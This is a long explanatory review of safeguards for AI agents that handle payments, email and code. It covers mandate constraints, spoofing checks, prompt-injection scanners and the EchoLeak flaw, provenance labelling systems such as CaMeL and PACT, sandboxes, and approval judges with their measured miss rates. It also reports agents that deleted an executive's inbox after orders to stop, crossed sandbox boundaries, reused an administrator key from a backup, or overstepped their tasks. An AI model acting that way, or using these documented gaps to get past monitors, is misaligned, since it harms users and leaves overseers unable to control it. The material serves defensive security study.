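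AP2's security document describes preventing prompt injection as infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore puts constraints in the mandates, such as a list of permitted payees or a price range, and checks the final purchase against them.

Someone still has to set those constraints. Louck and colleagues examined version 0.2.0, which includes two sample shopping agents. The first, for purchases made without the user present, sets a list of payees and a price range. The second, for purchases where the user confirms the cart, sets no constraints, and the software reports no violations when the list of constraints is empty. Microsoft's toolkit has the same problem when it runs without rules. A developer who starts from the second sample gets valid signatures but relies entirely on the user to read the cart.

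### What the payment system checks

A mandate limits a payment only if the system that moves the money enforces it. For card payments, the issuer can do this by creating a scoped token, a stand-in for the card number that works only for a given merchant, amount and period. The issuer checks all three before any money moves. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the agent this kind of card credential.

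A blockchain has no issuer, and the token contract checks the fields that the wallet signed without access to the mandate. Suppose a mandate authorises a payment of 240 USDC to Hill Plumbing for invoice 117 by five o'clock, through a named facilitator. In a standard x402 payment, the signed fields fix the payee, the amount and the deadline, so the contract enforces those. It can't enforce the invoice number or the choice of facilitator, because neither is in the signed message.

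You and colleagues call the difference the authority gap. If *M* is the mandate and *σ* the signature, the gap is

Auth(*σ*) \ Auth(*M*),

which is everything that a holder of the signature can make happen on the blockchain, minus everything the mandate allows. When the gap is empty, the signature permits exactly what the mandate does.

The paper compares 12 ways of authorising a payment, using their specifications to work out which of nine kinds of constraint the blockchain enforces for each. The constraints are the payee, the size of one transfer, the total, the deadline, who may submit the payment, which order it is for, which blockchain it is on, whether anything more can leave the wallet afterwards, and whether the payer can revoke it. The table shows six of the 12.

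| Way of authorising the payment | Constraints not enforced |
|---|---|
| Unlimited allowance | Payee, size, total, deadline, order, later withdrawals |
| Allowance for the exact amount | Payee, deadline, order |
| Standard x402 payment | Who may submit it, order |
| x402 payment with the terms in the one-time number | Who may submit it |
| Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol | None of the nine |
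| Mandatelock | None of the nine |

To check these predictions, the researchers ran local copies of code in use on Base. They drew 300 random mandates for each of 106 combinations of constraint and method and tried to violate the constraint, for a total of 31,800 trials. They skipped two other combinations because the blockchain itself determines the outcome. Every trial matched the predictions.

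That number makes the evidence look bigger than it is. All 300 trials of each combination had the same result, so the experiment amounts to 106 checks of how the code behaves. The same people both derived the predictions and wrote the tests, but the code is public and deterministic, so others could find a mistake fairly easily.

In a sample of 26,653 authorisations that went through on Base between 4 May and 16 November 2026, 98.7% used a route that lets anyone holding the signed message submit it. Only 0.5% used Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol, the one method in the sample known to fix both the terms and the submitter.

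This measures exposure, and You and colleagues did not observe anyone exploiting it. The possible harm is also limited, because the payee and amount are fixed, so a stranger who submits the payment can't redirect the money. The stranger could submit it before the proper facilitator does, making the merchant's own attempt fail and a customer who has paid appear not to have, or could hold it back until near the deadline. Of the payments whose details the researchers could read, half were valid for less than five more minutes at settlement, but 0.6% were valid for more than 30 more days.

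Without an order number, Hill Plumbing can't tell which of two unpaid invoices for 240 a payment covers if it checks only the payee and the amount. A dishonest customer could then claim the same payment for both. A merchant can avoid this by recording the one-time number that came with each request. According to earlier research that You and colleagues cite, most x402 sellers checked only the payee and the amount.

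### Closing the gap

Part of the remedy is to change how the payer's software chooses the one-time number. x402 software normally picks it at random, but it can instead use a hash of the mandate's terms, including the order. The merchant computes a hash the same way from its own invoice and accepts the payment only if the two match. This ties the payment to one order without changing the token contract, and in the tests settlement used exactly as much computation as before.

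To restrict who may submit the payment, USDC has a second type of authorisation that only the payee can submit. Most merchants have ordinary accounts, which can't act inside a facilitator's transaction, so the payee named in the signed authorisation has to be a program. You and your colleagues wrote one called Mandatelock.

In a Mandatelock payment, the user's wallet signs a message that names Mandatelock as the payee and contains the hash of the terms. The facilitator sends the terms and the signature to Mandatelock, which checks that the right facilitator is calling at a permitted time and recomputes the hash. Mandatelock then collects the money from the token contract and forwards the exact amount to the merchant in the same transaction. If anyone has changed a term, the recomputed hash doesn't match the signature and the payment fails.

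Mandatelock rejected all 10,800 test payments with an altered mandate. The researchers also prove that a signature made this way permits nothing beyond the mandate, unless somebody forges a signature or finds two sets of terms with the same hash. The proof assumes that the wallet software shows the user the true terms and computes the hash correctly.

Mandatelock uses 25% more computation than a USDC transfer that only the payee can submit. At the prices the researchers used, this adds $0.00018 per payment, which the facilitator pays. The increase is negligible on a plumber's bill, but on the median x402 payment of $0.0055 it raises the cost of settlement from 13% of the payment to 16%. For purchases that small, putting the terms in the one-time number may be enough, since a stranger who submits the payment can't steal it.

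Mandatelock also makes it harder for a guard to screen the merchant, because the signed message now names Mandatelock as the payee. In a test, the popular wallet MetaMask showed the user Mandatelock's address instead of the merchant's. A guard that screens the payee in the signed message would likewise check only Mandatelock's address. To check the merchant's address, it would have to read it from the mandate and confirm that the mandate matches the hash.

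Mandatelock also handles only single payments of an exact amount. It keeps no record of earlier payments, so it can't enforce a daily cap, and a wallet provider or a guard still has to keep the running total.

A valid signature doesn't show that the agent chose well. Louck and colleagues found that an agent can be led to make a purchase its user did not want while every signature in the chain remains valid. The protection a mandate gives depends on what the user puts in it. A mandate to pay the plumber 240 that omits the plumber's account details covers a forged bill for that amount as well as the genuine one.

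## Screening email: what the agent reads and what it sends

The forged plumber's bill arrives by email, so a guard may catch it before the agent proposes a payment. Email guards screen incoming messages before the model reads them and check outgoing messages before the mail provider sends them. Incoming checks mainly defend against outside attackers, while outgoing checks can also catch the agent's own mistakes.

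### Checking who sent an email

Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of an email. Three standards help the receiving server check the domain, which is the part of the address after the @ sign:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature against a key that the domain's owner has published.
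- With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the owner tells receivers whether to deliver, quarantine or reject a message if neither SPF nor DKIM confirms the domain in the "From" line.

If Hill Plumbing has set up these three standards for `hillplumbing.com`, a forger who puts that domain in the "From" line will usually fail the check. But the forger can register `hillplumbing-bills.com`, set up the standards correctly and pass. Someone who has broken into the plumber's real mailbox can also pass. A pass confirms the domain, but it doesn't show that the domain belongs to the plumber or that the bill is genuine.

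Mail providers normally run these checks and record the results in the message's headers. A harness may not pass those headers on to the model, but a guard can read them directly. According to Socket, the agent-guards package locally reads headers and looks for signs of spoofing, and it looks up SPF and DMARC records over the network. The lookup shows only what policy the domain's owner has set. The guard needs the mail provider's result to find out whether a particular message passed.

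Typical signs of spoofing include a familiar name in front of an unfamiliar address, a reply address at a different domain, and a domain that differs by one character from a known supplier's. Some of these have innocent explanations. For example, many small firms send invoices through accounting software, so the bill comes from the software company's domain and replies go to the firm. As with a new wallet address, it is usually better to warn the user about such a sign than to block the message.

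### Scanning the text for instructions

An email from a genuine sender can still contain a prompt injection, such as when a colleague forwards a message from a stranger. The agent-guards scanner looks for known attack phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It also looks for text the reader can't see, such as invisible characters or text hidden by the email's formatting.

Hidden text matters because the model may read something the user can't see. But many newsletters contain hidden text, often to control the preview line in the inbox, so a guard that blocked every email containing it would block a lot of ordinary mail. The harness could instead remove the hidden text and give the model only what a person would see.

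Known phrases are a weaker signal. A pattern matches only the wording it contains, and an attacker can word the same instruction in many other ways. The package's developer says that "novel phrasing gets through" and that anyone who reads the rules can word an attack to avoid them. The package checks for new rules about once a day, but somebody has to discover a new phrase before a rule can include it.

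A classifier is a model trained on examples of injections and ordinary text, so it can recognise new wording that resembles the examples without matching any of them. *The Guardians*, a blog post that reviews guard products, mentions two that target prompt injection, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Microsoft's Prompt Shields. Email is hard to classify because legitimate emails are full of requests. "Please send the signed contract to our lawyer" is an instruction, and whether the agent should follow it depends on who wrote it and what the user wants.

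Some defences rewrite the email instead of blocking it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DataFilter, a model that reads the user's request and the untrusted text, then removes hostile instructions from the text. The agent can still read the rest of the email, such as an invoice. But any instruction the filter misses reaches the agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that such methods generally offer no firm guarantee.

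### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security research group Aim Labs disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and documents. According to *The Guardians*, a single crafted email could make Copilot leak the most sensitive data in its session to an attacker, without the user clicking anything. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The email got past Microsoft's existing filter for prompt injection.

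Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is evidence that such a leak was possible, but we can't infer from it how often leaks happen. A guard on Copilot's outgoing mail would not have caught the leak, because the data would not have left by email.

The programmer Simon Willison attributes the risk of data theft to a combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. That is difficult for an email assistant because the inbox contains both private data and strangers' messages, and sending mail is part of the job. Builders can at least block the outgoing channels the assistant doesn't need and use a guard tool to screen what goes through the rest.

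### Checking an outgoing email

*Agent guards for Vercel AI SDK*, a guide from the security company Arcjet, describes a support agent with two tools. One reads a client's record, which includes bank details, and the other sends email. Only the sending tool has a guard, so the agent can use the record in its work, but the guard checks any email before the mail provider receives it.

The guard blocks an email if the recipient is not on an allowlist or if the body contains a bank account number or a routing number, the code that identifies a US bank. The allowlist comes from the application's records, so nothing the model reads or writes can add a name to it. A small model on the company's machine scans the body, and Arcjet receives only the result.

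The guide tests the guard with three requests:

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send "Your report is ready" to an approved address | Allow | The recipient is on the list and the body contains no bank details |
| Send the same message to an outside address | Block | The recipient is not on the list |
| Email the client's account details to the approved address | Block | The body contains bank details |

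In the last case, the guard overrides an explicit request. That is right if the company never sends bank details by email, but it is a false block if the approved address belongs to the client's accountant, who needs the details.

Arcjet warns developers that an unsent email doesn't prove the guard works. The model may have asked a question or masked the account numbers itself, and so never made a call for the guard to check. The demonstration therefore instructs the model to quote the details in full, and developers should look for a recorded verdict.

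Like Microsoft's toolkit, Arcjet's guard can be installed but inactive. Until the developer publishes the policy, Arcjet reports that it is not configured and does not deny the call. If the application sends a value under a mistyped name, the policy never takes effect, without warning. Arcjet advises developers to give the agent only tools that have guards.

The content check is the weaker of the two rules. A similar scanner in the agent-guards package looks for 22 password and access-key formats and three types of personal data, but it misses secrets in other formats. Such scanners can also miss names and remarks about someone's health, as in the earlier examples.

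An allowlist of recipients catches many leaks without interpreting the text, but it has to cover every address field, including CC and BCC. An allowed address may also belong to a mailing list with hundreds of members. Arcjet's example tool has only a recipient and a body, so a builder whose agent can attach files needs to check attachments too.

Limits on volume reduce the damage when the other checks fail. If a web page gets an agent to send a scam to all 800 of the user's contacts, a limit of 20 recipients a day would spread the sending over 40 days. The guard should count recipients instead of messages, because one email can go to all 800. A separate limit on emails to each recipient would interrupt a stream of abusive emails to one person, even if the user had ordered it. Neither limit prevents the agent from leaking information in a single email.

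An agent can also damage a mailbox without sending anything. Engadget reported that an assistant kept deleting a Meta executive's inbox after several orders to stop. Scanning incoming and outgoing text would not have helped, but limiting deletions could have, as could letting the agent move messages to the trash but not empty it. The order to stop should also go to the harness, which can revoke the agent's access, because a model may not follow an order sent as just another message.

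### The same call from two different people

The instruction "forward the March statements to this address" might come from the user or from a stranger's email. Both can produce the same tool call, with the same recipient and attachment, so a guard that checks only the call can't distinguish between them.

Ray tested whether judges can tell authorised tool calls from unauthorised ones when they are told where the instruction came from. The test used the final tool call from 123 AgentDojo tasks, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 26 attackers' goals. Each call appeared in two versions with the same wording but different labels. In the authorised version, the instruction was labelled as the user's request and another piece of text as untrusted tool output. In the unauthorised version, the labels were swapped.

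Each judge rated the risk of both versions. Its score is the share of pairs in which it rated the unauthorised version riskier, with ties counting half. A judge that received only the call would score exactly .5, because the call is the same in both versions. The table gives sizes in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Unauthorised version rated riskier | Same rating | Authorised version rated riskier | Score |
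|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0 | 123 | 0 | .500 |
| 3B | 15 | 108 | 0 | .561 |
| 7B | 116 | 6 | 1 | .967 |

The 3B judge scored (15 + 108/2)/123 = .561, with each tie counted as half. It gave both versions the same rating in 88% of the pairs, so no threshold could have separated those versions. The 7B judge distinguished the two versions in almost every pair. Model size may not explain the difference, since the test included only three models.

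Even .967 doesn't mean that a guard using the 7B judge would stop 97% of unauthorised calls, because both versions of a call can fall on the same side of the threshold, and the guard then treats them alike. The test also gave the judge the source of each piece of text. In a real system the harness has to record those sources, and ordinary code can then use the record without a judge.

### Labelling values by their origin

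With provenance tracking, the harness labels each value with its origin, such as the user's request or an email. The labels carry over when the agent combines values or derives a new one. Before each tool call, the guard checks the labels and refuses any sensitive argument, such as a recipient or an account number, that came from untrusted text. The guard doesn't need to classify that text as suspicious or safe.

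CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines these labels with a strict separation between planning and reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the main parts. Suppose the user asks the agent to email Dana a summary of the latest message from Hill Plumbing:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the message. It writes a short program that fetches the message, has it summarised and sends the summary to Dana.
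2. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the message and returns the summary.
3. The software that runs the program stores the summary with a label showing that it came from an email.
4. Before the program sends anything, a policy written in code checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

An order in the message to forward the user's tax records can't add that step to the program, because the planner finished the program without reading the message. The message can still affect the summary, so Dana might receive a false account number. If the program has branches, the message may also determine which one runs.

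The separation makes some tasks harder. If the plumber's message says only that the details are in an attachment, the program may have no step for opening it. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL doesn't let the agent revise its plan after seeing results, and that this lowers its success rate.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models. On a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task, putting CaMeL in each agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

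The models behind this average differed widely. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had few attacks left to prevent with the strongest models, although the researchers warn that better attacks may get through. They ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so these results measure the effect of separating planning from reading, not of checking labels. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL.

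The attacks that still succeeded all did so because one agent put untrusted text into its request to another, which treated the whole request as trusted. The researchers fixed this by passing untrusted values separately from instructions, with their labels attached, after which no attack succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a theoretical study, notes that tracking protects only the parts of a system it reaches, and that CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking is complete.

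Other researchers have found a larger drop in task completion. In a rerun of CaMeL for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the paper's own system. With no successes in 629 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, and attacks designed for CaMeL may succeed more often than those in a fixed benchmark.

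### Different rules for the recipient and the body

A newer system called PACT tries to keep this protection while blocking fewer legitimate emails. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but should not influence the recipient. A guard that blocks every call containing text from the web would block this task, but if it allowed all such calls, text on the page could determine who gets the email.

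PACT therefore sets a minimum level of trust for each argument. From lowest to highest, the levels are external material, tool output, the user's instructions and trusted constants. When the agent combines two values, *a* and *b*, the result gets the lower of their two levels:

trust(*a* combined with *b*) = min(trust(*a*), trust(*b*)).

An email body that combines the user's greeting with text from a web page is labeled external. The guard allows external content in the body but not in the recipient field, so it refuses an address taken from the same page. In a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80% when PACT stopped carrying these labels from step to step.

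Fan and colleagues also ran the systems on AgentDojo. In the table, security is the percentage of attacks that failed.

| Model | Tasks completed with no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Security with no defence | With either system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% |

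PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL. The test had only 27 attack tasks, so security of 96.3% means one attack succeeded and 88.9% means three did. With so few cases, the gain in security is much less clear than the loss of completed tasks. For two other Qwen models, PACT's security is 100% in the paper's table but 96.3% in its text.

The contrast with CaMeL may also be overstated. Fan and colleagues say that CaMeL checks a call as a whole, but *CaMeLoT* describes policies that receive each argument with its labels. Such a policy could allow web text in an email's body but block it as the recipient. PACT's advantage may come partly from letting the agent revise its plan, or from the policies the researchers chose for CaMeL.

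Assigning correct labels is the harder problem in practice. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic process identified an argument's role correctly 87.1% of the time and a value's origin 77.4% of the time. The origin errors mainly affected tasks that took something from the web and put it in an email. The guard blocks a legitimate email if the label is too strict, and may let an attacker choose the recipient if it is too permissive.

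*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss of completed tasks for a system that checks both provenance and what the user's request permits. The system completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an agent with no defence, and it had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. However, the tested version can restore a call that the provenance check has blocked, if the other check finds that the user's request permits it. The paper's strongest guarantee applies to a stricter version that the researchers did not test, so its effect on task completion is unknown.

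Many of these results are still preprints, so Wang and colleagues advise extra caution about research on runtime enforcement and information flow. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the whole chain of provenance.

### Trusted values and the user's permission

Checking provenance does little to catch an agent's own mistakes. If the agent sends a contract to the wrong Dana, the address still passes the check because it comes from the user's own contacts. An email to the user's manager to hurry an approval may also pass, since the agent may have used only trusted values. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore adds a check on whether the user's request calls for the particular argument the agent supplies.

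In a small test with 20 attacks and 20 legitimate tasks, this system blocked every attack but rejected five legitimate tasks, as did a check modelled on CaMeL. An allowlist of domains performed about as well against the attacks and rejected no legitimate tasks, because the test used only a few legitimate domains and all were on the list. For an agent that writes to the same few people, an allowlist may be the better choice.

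GAAP, a system from Stanley and colleagues, asks the user instead. It labels each piece of private data by name and records who may receive it. If the agent tries to email a file to someone new, GAAP pauses to ask whether that file may go to that address, then saves the answer. The client's bank details could then go to the accountant but no one else, which Arcjet's rule can't ensure.

GAAP treats a mistake the same way as an attack, so it would also ask before the agent sent a private file to the wrong person for the first time. It also tracks earlier disclosures. If an airline has received the user's passport number, GAAP treats the airline's later messages as possibly containing it and checks before the agent forwards one to a friend.

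In the researchers' tests, GAAP blocked all attempts to disclose private data and reduced task success by up to 10%. It protects only confidentiality, so it would not stop an agent from deleting an inbox or sending a hundred harmless but unwanted emails. And if a user carelessly approves a disclosure, GAAP doesn't prompt them again before the agent sends the same data to the same recipient.

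## Screening code: commands, packages and secrets

A coding agent can do damage without sending an email or a payment. Suppose Hill Plumbing has an agent build a booking page for its website. The agent writes source code, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), installs packages of other people's code and uploads its work using the firm's access keys, and each of these activities needs its own check.

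| Check | What the guard receives | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The text of new or changed files | Flag code that builds a command from a visitor's input |
| Shell commands | The command, before it runs | Block deletions outside the project folder |
| Packages | The package's name and version, and whether the agent wants to install or publish it | Refuse to install a package that is less than a day old |
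| Credentials | Outgoing text and its destination | Block access keys on their way to an unapproved site |

A guard has to check commands and packages before the agent runs or installs them, because a command takes effect as soon as it runs and many packages run their own code during installation. The guard can check source code after the agent has written it, since a flaw in the code does no harm until somebody runs the program.

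### Patterns in source code

The agent-guards package scans JavaScript, TypeScript and Python code with 31 text patterns. According to Socket, the scanner flags `exec("ls " + dir)` but not `exec(cmd)`. Both lines run text as a shell command. The first joins fixed text to a variable, and a website visitor who supplies that variable may be able to add a command. A pattern can detect the joining because it happens on the line itself.

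If the agent instead writes `cmd = "ls " + dir` and then `exec(cmd)`, the flaw is the same but is no longer visible in the call. The developer left this gap deliberately and keeps a test that confirms the gap exists. A rule that flagged every `exec(cmd)` would also flag programs that only run one fixed command.

Parsing would remove some of the scanner's false alarms. A parser converts code into a tree that shows which parts are calls, arguments, quoted text and comments, whereas a pattern treats all of them as text. Patterns for shell commands have the same weakness. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a guard that stopped an agent because a dangerous command appeared in text the agent was saving to a file, even though the agent was not running the command.

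To catch `exec(cmd)` only when it is dangerous, the scanner would need data-flow analysis, which follows values through the program. It marks outside data, such as a visitor's input, as tainted. If the program computes *x* from *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, then

taint(*x*) = taint(*y*₁) ∨ … ∨ taint(*y*ₙ),

where ∨ means "or". The analysis reports a flaw when a tainted value reaches `exec`. It would flag `exec(cmd)` if `dir` came from the booking form and pass it if `dir` was always the same folder.

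This takes longer and requires the rest of the program. No analysis can follow every value exactly in every program, so even this method will miss some flaws or raise some false alarms. The code check in LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source set of guards, is a compromise that combines text patterns with rules that match the code's structure.

The agent-guards package can also scan a change just before a developer commits it, but it then checks only the added lines. If an old line runs `exec("ls " + dir)` with a fixed folder, and the agent's change fills `dir` from the booking form, the old line becomes dangerous but the package doesn't scan it.

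### AgentTrust's rules for commands

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents an open-source guard for shell commands, file operations and web requests. The guard converts each command to plainer equivalents without running it, compares them with 42 risk patterns and 170 rules, and uses the most severe result. It can allow the action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. A warning does not stop the action. The guard allows the action by default if nothing matches, but asks for a review if it crashes.

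Yang wrote 300 test scenarios in six categories and labelled each with the correct verdict. Many resemble a scenario with the opposite label, such as a harmless command that deletes a project's downloaded packages and a nearly identical one that deletes the whole disk. In the table, a harmless action counts as flagged even if the guard only warned about it.

| Guard | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Median delay |
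|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple patterns | 0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, designed for chatbots | 96.2% | 0% | 3.6 s |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1.3 s |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules and judge | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1.5 s |

AgentTrust's rules flagged three of the 133 harmless actions and missed seven of the 129 dangerous ones. Adding the judge cut the misses to one but raised the false flags to 12, because the judge reviews whatever the rules did not block and can only make a verdict stricter.

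Yang wrote another 630 scenarios after freezing the rules, but when one exposed a gap, Yang added a rule and kept the scenario. The results therefore partly measure how well the rules handle cases that shaped them. The rules alone flagged 2.1% of harmless actions and missed 6.4% of dangerous ones. Adding the judge raised false alarms to 4.8% and cut misses to 0.3%.

More than half of these 630 actions were dangerous, a higher share than in ordinary work. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of the rules' flags would be correct, and about 2% with the judge.

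AgentTrust also looks for seven dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it out. Turning this feature off changed neither the accuracy nor the miss rate, because the tests presented each action alone. Its value in real sessions is therefore unknown.

### Checking a package before installing it

Three of AgentTrust's errors involved misspelled package names, which it can't detect without a list of real packages. A package guard can look up the name in a registry, a public collection that programmers download packages from. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

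If the package does not exist, the agent has misremembered or invented the name. If it does exist, that shows only that somebody has published something under that name. The guard can then require a minimum age, because malicious packages are often reported and removed soon after they appear. This rule also delays legitimate new releases, including urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions.

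A database of known vulnerabilities lists flaws that researchers have found in particular versions of packages. Programmers introduced most of these flaws by accident. A package published this morning usually has no entry, because nobody has examined it yet.

Lists of malicious packages go out of date for the same reason as lists of scam addresses. The agent-guards package updates its rules about once a day, so a user's copy will lack a new entry for about 12 hours on average and up to 24, in addition to the time it took somebody to discover the malicious package.

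Anyone who could alter an update to the list could remove a malicious package from it, so the developer signs each update, and the software checks the signature against a key that came with the original installation. If the check fails, the software discards the update and keeps the old rules. It also never returns to an older version automatically, so nobody can undo an entry by sending an older list with a valid signature. A signature doesn't show that the list is complete or that the latest update has arrived.

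The automatic checks in the Claude Code plug-in never use the network, so they can't look up whether a package exists or how old it is. To do that, the agent has to call the full check itself. A guard should also check a package's dependencies, since any of them may contain harmful code.

### Credentials on their way out

Many access keys have a fixed prefix and length, so a pattern can recognise them easily, but ordinary passwords have no such format. The agent-guards scanner misses a key that is split across several lines, even if the key has a familiar format. When the scanner finds a key, it can remove the value and return the rest of the text, so a false alarm need not stop the whole upload.

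An upload of source code that would be routine to a firm's private repository may be a leak if it goes to a public one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a guard for the company's coding agent that checks before an upload whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tracks secrets by the file they came from instead of their format. In the paper's example, a user wants to keep a sensitive inventory file on the machine but lets the agent upload a harmless status report. The agent uploads the report, overwrites it with the inventory, then reruns the same upload command. A guard that checks only the command would treat both uploads alike, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second.

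Tether uses labels like those in CaMeL and PACT, but attaches them to files, marking each file public or sensitive. A copy gets the original's label, no matter how many temporary files the agent copies it through. When the agent reads a sensitive file, Tether also labels the agent's working memory sensitive, along with every file the agent writes from then on.

A command that starts a script may not show which files the script will open. Tether therefore runs the command in a throwaway layer over the real files and records what the command does. It holds outgoing network requests at a local gateway. If the policy permits everything the command has done, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

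The record doesn't show exactly how data moved inside a script. When a script reads a labeled file and writes another, Tether therefore gives the new file the same label, even if the two have nothing in common. This causes some false blocks.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded coding tasks from two benchmarks, with 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless ones. Among the runs that Tether can track, it blocked every attack, with false-block rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. This result excludes attacks through databases or background services, and attacks that break no data-flow rule. Someone must also label the sensitive files beforehand, and an unlabelled password file would get no protection.

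### What a sandbox adds

The throwaway layer in Tether is a kind of sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. A sandbox limits what a command can reach, regardless of the guard's verdict. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* distinguishes between the sandbox and the approval policy for the company's coding agent, Codex. The sandbox determines where the agent can write, whether it can reach the network and which files remain protected. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask for approval.

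Suppose a judge wrongly allows a command that deletes every file it can reach. If the sandbox contains only the folder for the booking page, Hill Plumbing loses that folder but not its accounts. If the sandbox has no access keys and no network connection, a command inside it can't leak the keys.

A sandbox can't distinguish harmful actions from useful ones inside its boundary. The agent can still delete a day's unsaved work, or write a flawed web page that the firm later publishes. If the sandbox permits a connection to one website, data can leave through that connection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that each new capability needs configuring, and that tasks requiring access to the network or the host machine break the isolation.

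As with other rules, software has to enforce the boundary. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents. An enforced gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs. One agent tried a forbidden operation seven times, including with an administrator's access key from a backup file, and the gate refused every attempt.

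### Judges that approve commands

Coding agents have traditionally asked the user before running a risky command. Developers now offer an automated judge that decides instead. OpenAI's version, Auto-review, checks actions that would reach outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use within OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The judge approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven.

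If the judge reviewed all 10,000 and denied the same share, it would deny about 97. The sandbox spares users many interruptions, but the judge never checks harmful actions that stay inside it.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code lets read-only tools and edits inside the project folder go ahead, while the judge reviews most other actions, including shell commands. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for approval and keeps text on a web page from reaching the judge, but it also means the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

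The judge first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, this step alone had a false-block rate of 8.5%. The judge then reconsiders each flagged action with more careful reasoning, which cut the false-block rate to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its task, the second step raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both steps could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

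In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change, for example, does not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic published newer figures when it made auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026. The table combines them with Anthropic's March figures and OpenAI's April figures.

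| Judge | Harmful test cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | 52 real actions that overstepped the task | 17% |
| Auto mode, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August | Dangerous commands from 1,053 test sessions | 11% |
| Auto mode, August | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% |
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
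| Auto-review, April | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |
| Auto-review, April | Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 3.9% |

These rates come from different tests, so they don't show which product is better. They also depend heavily on which cases are counted. When OpenAI included injections that led to deleted or altered data, Auto-review's miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%, although OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not very serious. The rate in the Apollo tests fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the judge more information about the files and systems it protects. The judge also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

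Auto-review denied 0.9% of a sample of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. The August article gives no new false-block rate for auto mode. It reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, included a denial, and cites this as evidence that the judge is "doing real work". But at the false-block rate from March, a session of 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial, so this figure doesn't show that any of the denials were correct.

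Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three new Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the judge had almost nothing to prevent. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result.

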